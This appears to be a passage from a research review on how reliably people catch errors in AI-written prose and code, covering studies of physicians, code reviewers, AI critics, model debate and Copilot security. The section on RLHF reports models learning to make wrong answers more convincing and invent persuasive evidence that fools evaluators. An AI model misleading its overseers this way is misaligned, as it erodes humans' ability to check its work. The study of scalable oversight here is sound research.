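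The detection rate for misspellings is higher than most of the rates in the code experiments, but misspellings are about the easiest errors to find in prose. A fairer comparison would be with syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a programmer's software finds automatically. Reviewers of AI-written prose most need to catch false statements and important omissions.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

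Many doctors now answer patients' messages through an online portal, and some use AI to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch errors in the drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending.

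Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, so several physicians must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in it. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

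These physicians had the expertise to judge the replies, which were written in ordinary prose. But the medical content had to be exact, because one wrong instruction can harm a patient even if the rest of the reply is kind and clear. The detection rate was lower than in most of the code experiments. Lawyers who file AI-written briefs citing nonexistent cases make the same kind of mistake as these physicians, but a made-up case is easier to check than an omission because the lawyer can look it up.

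The study was small, and four errors are too few to represent the errors in real drafts. It also doesn't show that AI caused the misses. Every physician reviewed AI drafts, so there was no comparison with how many errors they would have missed in a colleague's drafts or made in their own. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity doesn't explain the result. The physicians' task was to answer patients, and they may have read the drafts for meaning first and errors second, as the students in Harris and Perfetti's last group did.

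Recognising AI writing is a separate skill from recognising errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues with ten replies from an early AI model and ten from doctors. Participants identified 73% of the AI replies and 50% of the doctors', which gives a d′ of about 0.6, roughly the same as for the altered photographs. The AI's replies and the doctors' did not differ significantly in accuracy, so even someone who could always identify the AI's work wouldn't have known which replies to correct.

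In everyday use, doctors seem to change AI drafts more than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. This is encouraging, but a doctor who edits a draft hasn't necessarily caught an error. Many edits shorten a reply or alter its tone, and a count of edits leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.

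Larger studies of real messages have the same limitation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers there compared AI drafts with doctors' replies from 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients. They were concerned with the time doctors spend correcting mistakes, which reflects only the mistakes doctors catch. Measuring the ones they miss would require someone to check the replies again after the doctors had approved them.

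## Comparisons that apply one method to both kinds of output

Harris and Perfetti's students missed 17% of the misspellings in a biography and 48% of the missing words. Basili and Selby's professionals missed half of the errors in their programs, which is about three times the rate for misspellings but close to the rate for missing words. The gap between prose and code therefore depends on which prose errors are counted. The two experiments also differed in the people, the time they had and the number of errors per page, any of which could change the detection rate.

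A fair comparison would give the same reviewers both kinds of output and equal time for each. It would use errors that take equal effort to understand, and enough correct work to measure false alarms. None of the experiments below does all of this. In *Decoding the representation of code in the brain*, Floyd, Santander and Weimer scanned the brains of 29 people as each reviewed both code and prose. Programming languages and ordinary language produced distinct patterns of brain activity, but this doesn't show whether reviewers miss more errors in code or in prose.

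### How much reasoning an error demands

*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) collects detection rates from research on proofreading, software and spreadsheets. In all these studies, people went through every word, statement or formula.

| What people checked | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Prose: misspellings that aren't words ("ther" for "there") | 85% to 95% |
| Prose: misspellings that are words ("love" for "live") | about 70% |
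| Prose: grammatical errors | far lower |
| Software, one inspector | 40% to 60% |
| Software, a group of inspectors | 70% to 80% |
| Spreadsheets, one inspector | 50% to 60% |

At first sight, prose is easier to check than code. But detection rates also fall within prose, as readers need to understand more of the sentence to notice the error. They fall in a similar way within spreadsheets, for which Panko gives rough figures for three kinds of error:

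- slips, such as a typing mistake or a click on the wrong cell: 85% to 99%
- formula errors, where the developer chose the wrong calculation or wrote it incorrectly: 40% to 60%
- modelling errors, such as a wrong requirement or an omission: about 0%

People find slips in a spreadsheet about as often as they find misspellings in an essay, even though a spreadsheet is exact. Mathematics fits the same pattern. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a study by Allwood in which students solving mathematical problems found and corrected only about half of their logical errors.

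Length also has a similar effect in both. Proofreaders find fewer errors in long words, and spreadsheet inspectors find fewer in long formulas.

The amount of reasoning needed to detect an error seems to matter more than the kind of output it is in. But the table can't settle the question, because its figures for prose cover nothing harder than grammar, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence or a paragraph that leaves out the main objection. It compares some of the easiest errors in prose with a mixture of easy and hard errors in code. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, most of the doctors failed to deal with the errors in AI-drafted messages, which suggests that detection rates for errors of reasoning in prose would be low too.

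The 0% figure for modelling errors is probably too low for reviewers who have a good specification. Basili and Selby's code readers found more than half of the omissions when they could compare the program with a description of what it should do.

Reviewers might miss a larger share of errors in code than in prose, even if equally demanding errors are equally hard to find in both, because a larger share of the errors in code could be demanding. Automatic checks also change the share of demanding errors by removing many slips from both code and prose before review.

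### Training a model on human approval

According to the argument in the theoretical section, training an AI system on people's approval should leave errors that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on reading questions and programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to get high scores from the reward model.

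The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. For each question, the AI model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was typically about 5,000 tokens (well over 3,000 words), which is more than most people can read in that time.

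The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the exercise's own tests, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained two reading models, one with a reward model built for the task and the other with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing an exercise's two simplest tests.

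The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The first two rows of this table cover only the questions that the models got wrong both times.

| | Reading, reward model for the task | Reading, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Detection rate | 59% → 35% | 53% → 30% | 70% → 52% |
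| All verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' answers, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators did worse than chance.

After training, evaluators approved about 14 more programs in every hundred and made about 14 more mistakes in every hundred. Since the number of correct programs hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the evaluators had become less sensitive, meaning worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, and not just readier to approve everything.

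Both groups tried at least as hard after the model was trained. Code evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Readers used the full three minutes both times.

The trained model's programs tended to be harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small parts, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed all of an evaluator's tests but failed almost three quarters of the exercise's tests. The untrained model's program for the same exercise passed more of the exercise's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

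The trained model's programs also had fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first. One exercise asked whether a ticket seller who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked back at the previous two customers, which causes problems near the front of the queue, and evaluators easily noticed this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed five tests that evaluators wrote.

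On reading questions, the trained models' invented evidence was more persuasive and their arguments were more consistent. Before training, a model's argument might start in support of one answer and end in support of the other, which revealed the error.

### Whether programs or reading suffered more

The detection rate fell by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by half or slightly more in all three experiments. Neither comparison supports the idea that people's checking gets worse faster for programs. The difference between the two drops could also be due to chance, since each experiment had only about 100 questions that the models got wrong both times, and only ten people judged the programs.

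Evaluators also detected more of the wrong programs than of the wrong reading answers, before and after training. But the people who checked programs had over three times as long, could run the programs, and were not the same people who checked the reading answers. The reading questions also weren't really an approximate task, because each had one right answer. The experiment therefore compares programs with factual claims about a text, and can't show how people would judge the quality of an essay.

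Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a bigger problem with the reading results when they examined the experiment's code for their paper *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. During training, the code had cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, and could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model therefore got the same reward for inventing an answer as for finding one, and had little to learn except how to be persuasive.

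When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, a different prompt and complete passages, the reward and the accuracy of the answers both rose substantially. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy dropped, but the model still didn't gain reward by becoming less accurate. The shortened passages were therefore not the only reason for the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations.

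Wen and colleagues replied that many companies shorten inputs during training. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text either. This fairly describes some human reviewers, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to find the answer.

A milder version of the same fault cut off roughly 30% of the exercise descriptions in the programming experiment. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect on programs. The reading results are therefore more likely than the programming results to exaggerate what ordinary training does, and programs might be the worse case under better conditions. Evaluators still approved more wrong answers in both tasks, whatever made the models more convincing.

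When Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers to reading questions and for programs that passed all of an exercise's tests, the models answered more questions correctly and misled evaluators far less. This training was possible because both tasks had an answer key.

### AI critiques of summaries and code

Other research tries to help people notice what they would otherwise miss. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable AI model while working on difficult questions (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). They did substantially better than either the model alone or people working without it.

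An assistant that writes critiques has the narrower task of pointing out flaws in someone else's work. Researchers at OpenAI tried critiques first on summaries, which are mostly approximate artifacts, and two years later on code.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to list everything wrong with summaries of a passage. Some workers saw eight AI-written critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Other workers had written some of the summaries to be misleading, with a flaw meant to be hard to notice. Workers found 27% of these planted flaws without the critiques and 45% with them.

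The unaided detection rate of 27% is lower than most of the rates in the code experiments. People can evidently miss most of the serious flaws in a prose summary, even one without specialised notation, if the writer has tried to hide them.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared human code reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they trained to write critiques. Contractors planted subtle bugs in short programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors, typically with five years' experience of Python, reviewed the programs. The reviewers usually spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The contractors' reviews were short, and some contractors didn't know the software libraries that the programs used.

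In a test on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors wrote much more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's critique. They often deleted its suggestions and less often added their own. With CriticGPT, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad suggestions.

Critiques helped in both experiments, but the results don't show that critiques help more with code. Saunders and colleagues measured the share of planted flaws that people found, while McAleese and colleagues had other contractors rate how comprehensive each assisted review was. The second experiment also used a much stronger AI model.

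CriticGPT's performance on other kinds of work is another reason for doubt. McAleese and colleagues had it examine ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. Part of the difference arises because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference doesn't measure how much the critiques helped the contractors. But a model trained to find bugs was clearly useful outside code too.

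### False alarms from assisted reviewers

In the summary experiment, helping workers find more flaws hardly changed the share of their criticisms that were false. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid, and they accepted 73% of those from unaided workers and 71% of those from assisted workers.

Assisted workers made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Combined with the percentages, this implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. A criticism was about as likely to be valid as before, but someone who has to answer every criticism would have more invalid ones to deal with.

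For code, McAleese and colleagues counted how often a review contained an invented bug or a nitpick (a trivial complaint). Reviews by contractors working alone had these problems least often, reviews by an AI model working alone had them most often, and reviews by contractors working with CriticGPT were in between.

This doesn't show that assistance causes more false alarms in code than in summaries. A longer review is more likely to contain at least one wrong comment, even if the quality of its comments stays the same. If a quarter of all comments are wrong, a review with two comments has a 44% chance of containing a wrong one, and a review with four has a 68% chance. Nitpicks also aren't all false alarms, since some are true.

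False alarms should be easier to dismiss in code, where reported flaws are easier to confirm. Panko similarly distinguishes Eureka errors, which are easy to prove once someone finds them, from Cassandra errors, which are hard to prove even then. A wrong loop counter is a Eureka error, while an unrealistic assumption about next year's sales is a Cassandra error, even in a spreadsheet full of exact formulas.

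People sometimes accept bad advice about prose too. Panko describes a 2005 study by Galletta and colleagues in which students who used a grammar checker wrote essays with worse grammar than students who didn't, often because they accepted its incorrect suggestions. Reviewers who can't tell which suggestions are wrong can therefore do worse with assistance than without it.

### Debates between models

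The largest comparison across tasks offers little evidence that debate between AI systems works best for exact problems, although its judges were all AI models. One might expect that advantage because debate borrows from proof systems in computer science.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds. Four AI models served as judges. Three were weaker than the debaters, and the fourth was also Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers compared the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they answered on their own.

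| Questions | Could the judge see all the material? | Effect of debate on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About an article | No, only the debaters could read it | Better for three of the four judges |
| Mathematics and coding, logic, science, general knowledge | Yes | Little or no improvement for the two middle judges, worse for the weakest and strongest |
| With images | Yes | No significant difference |

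Debate helped most with prose, probably because the judge hadn't read the article. Judges did better still when they could read it themselves. For the other questions, the debaters had more skill than most of the judges but no extra information, and their arguments added little. These results depend on what the judge knows, and they don't show that debate suits exact artifacts better than approximate ones, or the reverse.

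Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a method called consultancy, where a single AI model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. They looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, had chosen which answer to argue for. Judges were much more likely to reject a wrong choice after a debate than after consultancy, but also somewhat less likely to accept a right one. Debate thus increased both detection and false alarms, as a more suspicious judge would. Which method was more accurate overall depended on the questions and the judge.

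Debate experiments with human judges have mostly used reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues report that debates between people didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy in two experiments from 2022. In a 2023 experiment, skilled human debaters helped judges, but GPT-4 debaters didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters, with both human and AI judges. These experiments don't show whether debate would help a person judge a 1,000-line program or a long proof.

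### One model reviewing another's code

AI models have improved a lot since these experiments, and developers now often have one model review another's code. A 2026 experiment shows how this can go wrong.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests then determined whether the returned program worked.

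Claude's drafts worked on 106 of the problems and GPT-5.5's on 83. The percentages in the table are the paper's counts divided by these totals.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Working programs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 106 |
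| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 96 |

A reviewer's false alarm can break a working program. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 working programs, and only ten were faulty to begin with. Even if it had fixed all ten, more programs would have been faulty than without the review. This is the problem of rare errors described in the first section.

Both models also fixed a smaller share of Claude's errors than of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own errors and only 30% of Claude's. Claude's remaining errors may have been harder to see or in harder problems. Claude might also have missed errors in its own drafts because it had the same blind spots when it reviewed them, but this can't explain GPT-5.5's lower rate on Claude's errors. With only ten faulty drafts, chance could account for much of the difference.

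The counts are an imperfect measure of review because they leave out false alarms that led to harmless changes and errors that the reviewer noticed but failed to fix. In at least one fix, the reviewer only removed formatting that had prevented the program from running and didn't correct its logic. The experiment also covered only one pair of models and short, self-contained programs. Xiang and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which AI reviewers systematically overcorrected when judging whether code met its requirements.

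Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and concluded that helpful reviews tended to fix one small fault, while harmful ones threw away a working approach and started again. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct method for finding medians with a new one that failed the tests. The researchers suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether a draft needs any change. A person could also make that decision, much as the contractors deleted CriticGPT's bad suggestions.

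## Experiments on people reviewing code that is, or is said to be, written by AI

People may review an AI system's code differently from a colleague's. Knowing that AI wrote it may make them more suspicious or more trusting, and the code may contain different errors from the ones a person would make. Experimenters can isolate the effect of reviewers' beliefs about the author by showing everyone the same code and changing only the stated author.

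### Looking at labelled code

Researchers began running these experiments before AI models could write whole programs, when the machine author was a tool that repaired simple bugs. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) asked ten students to accept or reject six patches (bug fixes) to a program for drawing charts. For each student, they randomly labeled three patches as the work of a repair tool and the other three as the work of an invented programmer.

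The students judged 65% of the machine-labelled patches correctly and 60% of the human-labelled ones, and spent just under six minutes on a patch with either label. With only 30 reviews per label, Bertram and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Eye tracking did show a difference in attention: students looked more at the code when reviewing human-labelled patches and more at the tests when reviewing machine-labelled ones. Repair tools often produce patches that pass the tests without fixing the underlying problem, so it makes sense to check whether the tests are good enough, but a reviewer who spends the time on them sees less of what the patch does.

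*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but comments in two of each participant's files labelled certain passages as AI-generated. Every passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

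Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, though the label made little difference to very short ones. It added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. The average length of their eye movements from one place to the next stayed the same. Khojah and colleagues treat short movements as a sign of careful reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly.

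This may undervalue the extra time, because someone who reads a passage twice makes the same jumps twice but may notice something on the second reading. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code longer also found more bugs, though they may have looked longer because they had noticed a bug. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many each participant found, so the experiment can't show whether the label improved the detection rate.

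Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Seven participants used the prompt as a requirement and went back and forth to check that the code met it. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from having something to compare the code with, which had helped Basili and Selby's readers notice omissions. If so, programmers could get the same benefit by attaching a short statement of purpose to code they wrote themselves.

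Twenty of the 32 participants said the label made no difference to how they reviewed. One engineer with 12 years' experience had decided that "it's all code". The other 12 participants changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked its style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. The label may therefore lead reviewers who trust AI more to miss the more serious errors.

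### Suspicion and accuracy

Several older experiments found that programmers trusted a patch more if they thought a person had written it, according to *An Eye for Trust* (2026). In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested whether this preference changes people's decisions. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed the answers of the 93 who consented to their use and passed enough attention checks.

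Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. One let a specially made ZIP file write outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. For each, participants chose between two patches that had both passed the relevant tests. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and an AI model the other, and let them choose again. AI models had written both. The table gives the share of choices that participants reversed.

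| | Told that a person wrote the patch they chose | Told that AI wrote the patch they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Everyone | 12 of 186 (6%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

Some people changed their minds even after hearing that a person had written their first choice, so the label accounts for only about 11 of the 17 percentage points. The professionals showed no preference for the human's patch, but they made only 28 choices under each condition, too few to rule out an effect as large as the students'.

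The researchers had checked that every patch fixed the vulnerability without breaking anything else, so a student who switched didn't avoid an error or introduce one. In signal detection terms, the students became more willing to reject a patch when they thought AI had written it, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could tell good patches from bad ones.

Students mentioned security in 49% of the reasons they gave and professionals in only 27%, although the task was to fix a security flaw. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because the patches had passed their tests, and focused instead on how well the code was written. If reviewers do this at work, better automatic checks could make them less attentive to the errors those checks miss.

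*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) reports that programmers often didn't recognise code as AI-written unless told. Those who knew checked and repaired it better, but they also had a heavier mental workload. The effect may resemble that of Braz and colleagues' instruction to look for security issues. In both cases, reviewers could already find some errors that they otherwise missed.

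All the code in that experiment came from AI, so the improvement doesn't show whether AI code is harder to check than code written by people. The improvement also may not last, because a label that can prompt extra care when it marks one passage in a file would probably have less effect if it appeared on nearly everything a programmer reviewed.

### Security code written with Copilot

Most experiments with real AI code have asked people to write programs with an AI assistant, which requires them to check its suggestions as they go. In the best-known early example, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Other experiments from that period had different results. In one with 58 students, using an assistant increased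 critical security bugs by at most 10%, and in another with 25 people, an assistant improved security on harder problems.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. The developers knew the researchers would assess security as well as whether the programs worked.

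One task was to write code that connects securely to a server. All 44 programs worked and none was fully secure.

| Flaw in the connection code | Without Copilot (22 programs) | With Copilot (22 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Allows an outdated encryption standard, or doesn't specify one | 19 | 18 |
| Accepts any certificate as proof of the server's identity | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't check that the certificate belongs to the right server | 22 | 22 |

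Every developer, with or without AI, omitted the check in the last row. Without this check, an attacker with a valid certificate for one website can impersonate another. The program still connects normally when there is no attacker, so running it against the real server would not reveal the flaw.

In the other, harder task, developers had to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Twenty of the 22 people with Copilot got it working, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. None of the working programs was fully secure, so Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that worked well enough to use, although it had no significant effect on how secure the code was.

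After each task, the developers said whether they believed they had solved it securely. Only eight of the 44 said no after working without Copilot, and three of the 44 after working with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and part of it may be because more people failed to get the Gmail program working without Copilot, which gave them a reason to say no however secure they thought the code was. The clearer result is that most developers failed to recognise insecure code in both conditions.

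Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but Copilot's first answer still had all three flaws in the table. When the developer asked it to check again, it fixed the code that accepted any certificate. The other developer asked for a security review of the Gmail program and received useful advice, but finished without acting on it.

Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for security improvements to 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing server check in 42%, but it didn't mention several protections missing from the Gmail programs. GPT-4o is old by late 2026 standards, and newer models may include more of these protections without a reminder. Developers will still have trouble noticing that a protection is missing if they don't know it should be there.

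Developers don't always apply what they know about security, though. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None asked for security measures in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers who use AI tend to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how large this shift is. If the shift is real, the detection rate matters more, because reviewers have to catch problems that a careful author would have avoided.

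### Relying on an AI system's advice

The label experiments suggest that people are more suspicious of AI code, whereas automation bias would make them too trusting. Both can be true if trust depends on what the AI system is doing. People may be wary of code that someone else got from an AI system but still accept a suggestion they requested for their own work.

Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received deliberately insecure code from ChatGPT. The developers often trusted it, even when it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Trust in AI can't fully explain why they accepted MD5, since many of Braz and colleagues' reviewers also overlooked it in human-written code. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the developers' use of insecure code.

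Having an AI system review the code before a person does can create a different problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. With these reviews, the experts found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. OpenAI's CriticGPT helped contractors write more comprehensive reviews, but a review can list more problems without including more of the serious ones.

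An AI review can also discourage people from searching further. One developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume "the bot would have written it" if there were any other problem. The controlled study offers limited support for this worry. The experts found as many serious problems with an AI review as without one, so the AI reviews don't seem to have entirely replaced their own search.

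### Learning with an AI assistant

Reviewers need to understand code to find errors in it, and programmers have traditionally gained much of that understanding by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI assistance interferes with that learning. They gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. More than half of the developers had at least seven years' experience.

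The researchers randomly assigned half the developers an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as quickly as possible. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read, and find errors in, code that used it.

In early trials, between a quarter and a third of the comparison group used AI despite being told to work without it. So for the main experiment, the researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and watched screen recordings.

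The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (the paper calls this 17%, although it is 15% of 27 points). They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The difference in scores was largest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to what a reviewer does, and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that both groups had read plenty of code during the tasks, but people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

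The scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
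| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% |

This table is suggestive at best. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the groups are very small, and Shen and Tamkin didn't formally test the differences between them. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, and those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling already.

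Random assignment makes the overall difference more trustworthy, but the experiment covered about half an hour of learning followed immediately by a quiz. It suggests that someone who encounters a new library only through an assistant's code will be less prepared to find mistakes in that code. It doesn't show that experienced programmers lose existing skills, or that the developers with AI would have missed more errors in a real review.

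Other experiments on learning have produced mixed results. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports that beginners who had practised with an AI code generator scored 66% on modifying programs without it, compared with 58% for those who had practised alone. The difference wasn't significant, but it gives no sign that the generator harmed learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those given access to an assistant later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, people who had received assistance later did worse without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

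The same review covers an essay-writing experiment with 117 people. ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned about the subject. There is too little evidence to say whether AI interferes more with learning to check code than with learning to check prose. The effect on learning may depend more on how people use the assistant than on whether they use it for code or prose.

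### Whether AI code is harder to review

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers are at a severe disadvantage with AI code. Without AI, he says, programmers who don't understand a system generally can't change it successfully, so their ignorance soon shows. With AI, they can submit a change that passes the automatic tests and wrongly believe they understand it.

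In Mousavi and colleagues' Gmail task, more than half of the developers working alone failed to produce a working program. Copilot helped nearly everyone produce one, but it did not make the programs secure. The need to get a program working only ever constrained its author, because a colleague reviewing the change could always approve it without understanding it, whoever wrote it. When AI writes the code, the reviewer loses an author who can explain it. The reviewer can ask the AI system for an explanation, but may then have to check that as well.

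Spinellis also cites psychological research showing that people overestimate how well they understand things. This is a good reason to distrust a reviewer's confidence in any code, whether or not AI wrote it. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study overestimated how many errors they had found in human-written programs, and most of the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study wrongly trusted their code even when they had written it without AI.

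His strongest claim about AI code is that its errors look plausible. A language model produces likely continuations of text, so even its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. A person's mistake may instead come from a lapse or misunderstanding that a programmer who thinks differently can spot.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors* found that AI code had better syntax than human code but weaker logic, and logic errors usually take more reasoning to detect. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared large numbers of programs and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in AI code. But it also found that AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, which should make it easier to read.

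Evidence from practitioners is less favourable to Spinellis. In a survey reported in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), practitioners said that most kinds of AI bug were easy to diagnose. The exceptions were misread instructions and missing corner cases (unusual inputs that the program doesn't handle), which were also the bugs that most resembled human ones. One would expect the opposite if errors were hard to find because a machine had made them. However, practitioners can only report bugs they noticed, and the survey concerned much weaker models than today's. As models improve, the easy bugs are likely to disappear first.

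The most direct test would compare how often the same reviewers catch bugs in real AI code and real human code, given the same time for each. Searches of the literature found no such experiment. McAleese and colleagues' contractors looked for bugs in programs ChatGPT had written, but had no human-written programs for comparison. Khojah and colleagues used planted faults and labels, but no AI-written code.

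Such an experiment could plant the same errors in AI-written and human-written versions of a program, which would show whether the style of AI code makes errors harder to see. It could instead use the errors each author actually made, which would also capture any difference in the kinds of mistake. The two designs might well give opposite results, because AI code could be easier to read line by line and still contain errors that take more reasoning to find.

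## Workplace records and surveys as AI output grows

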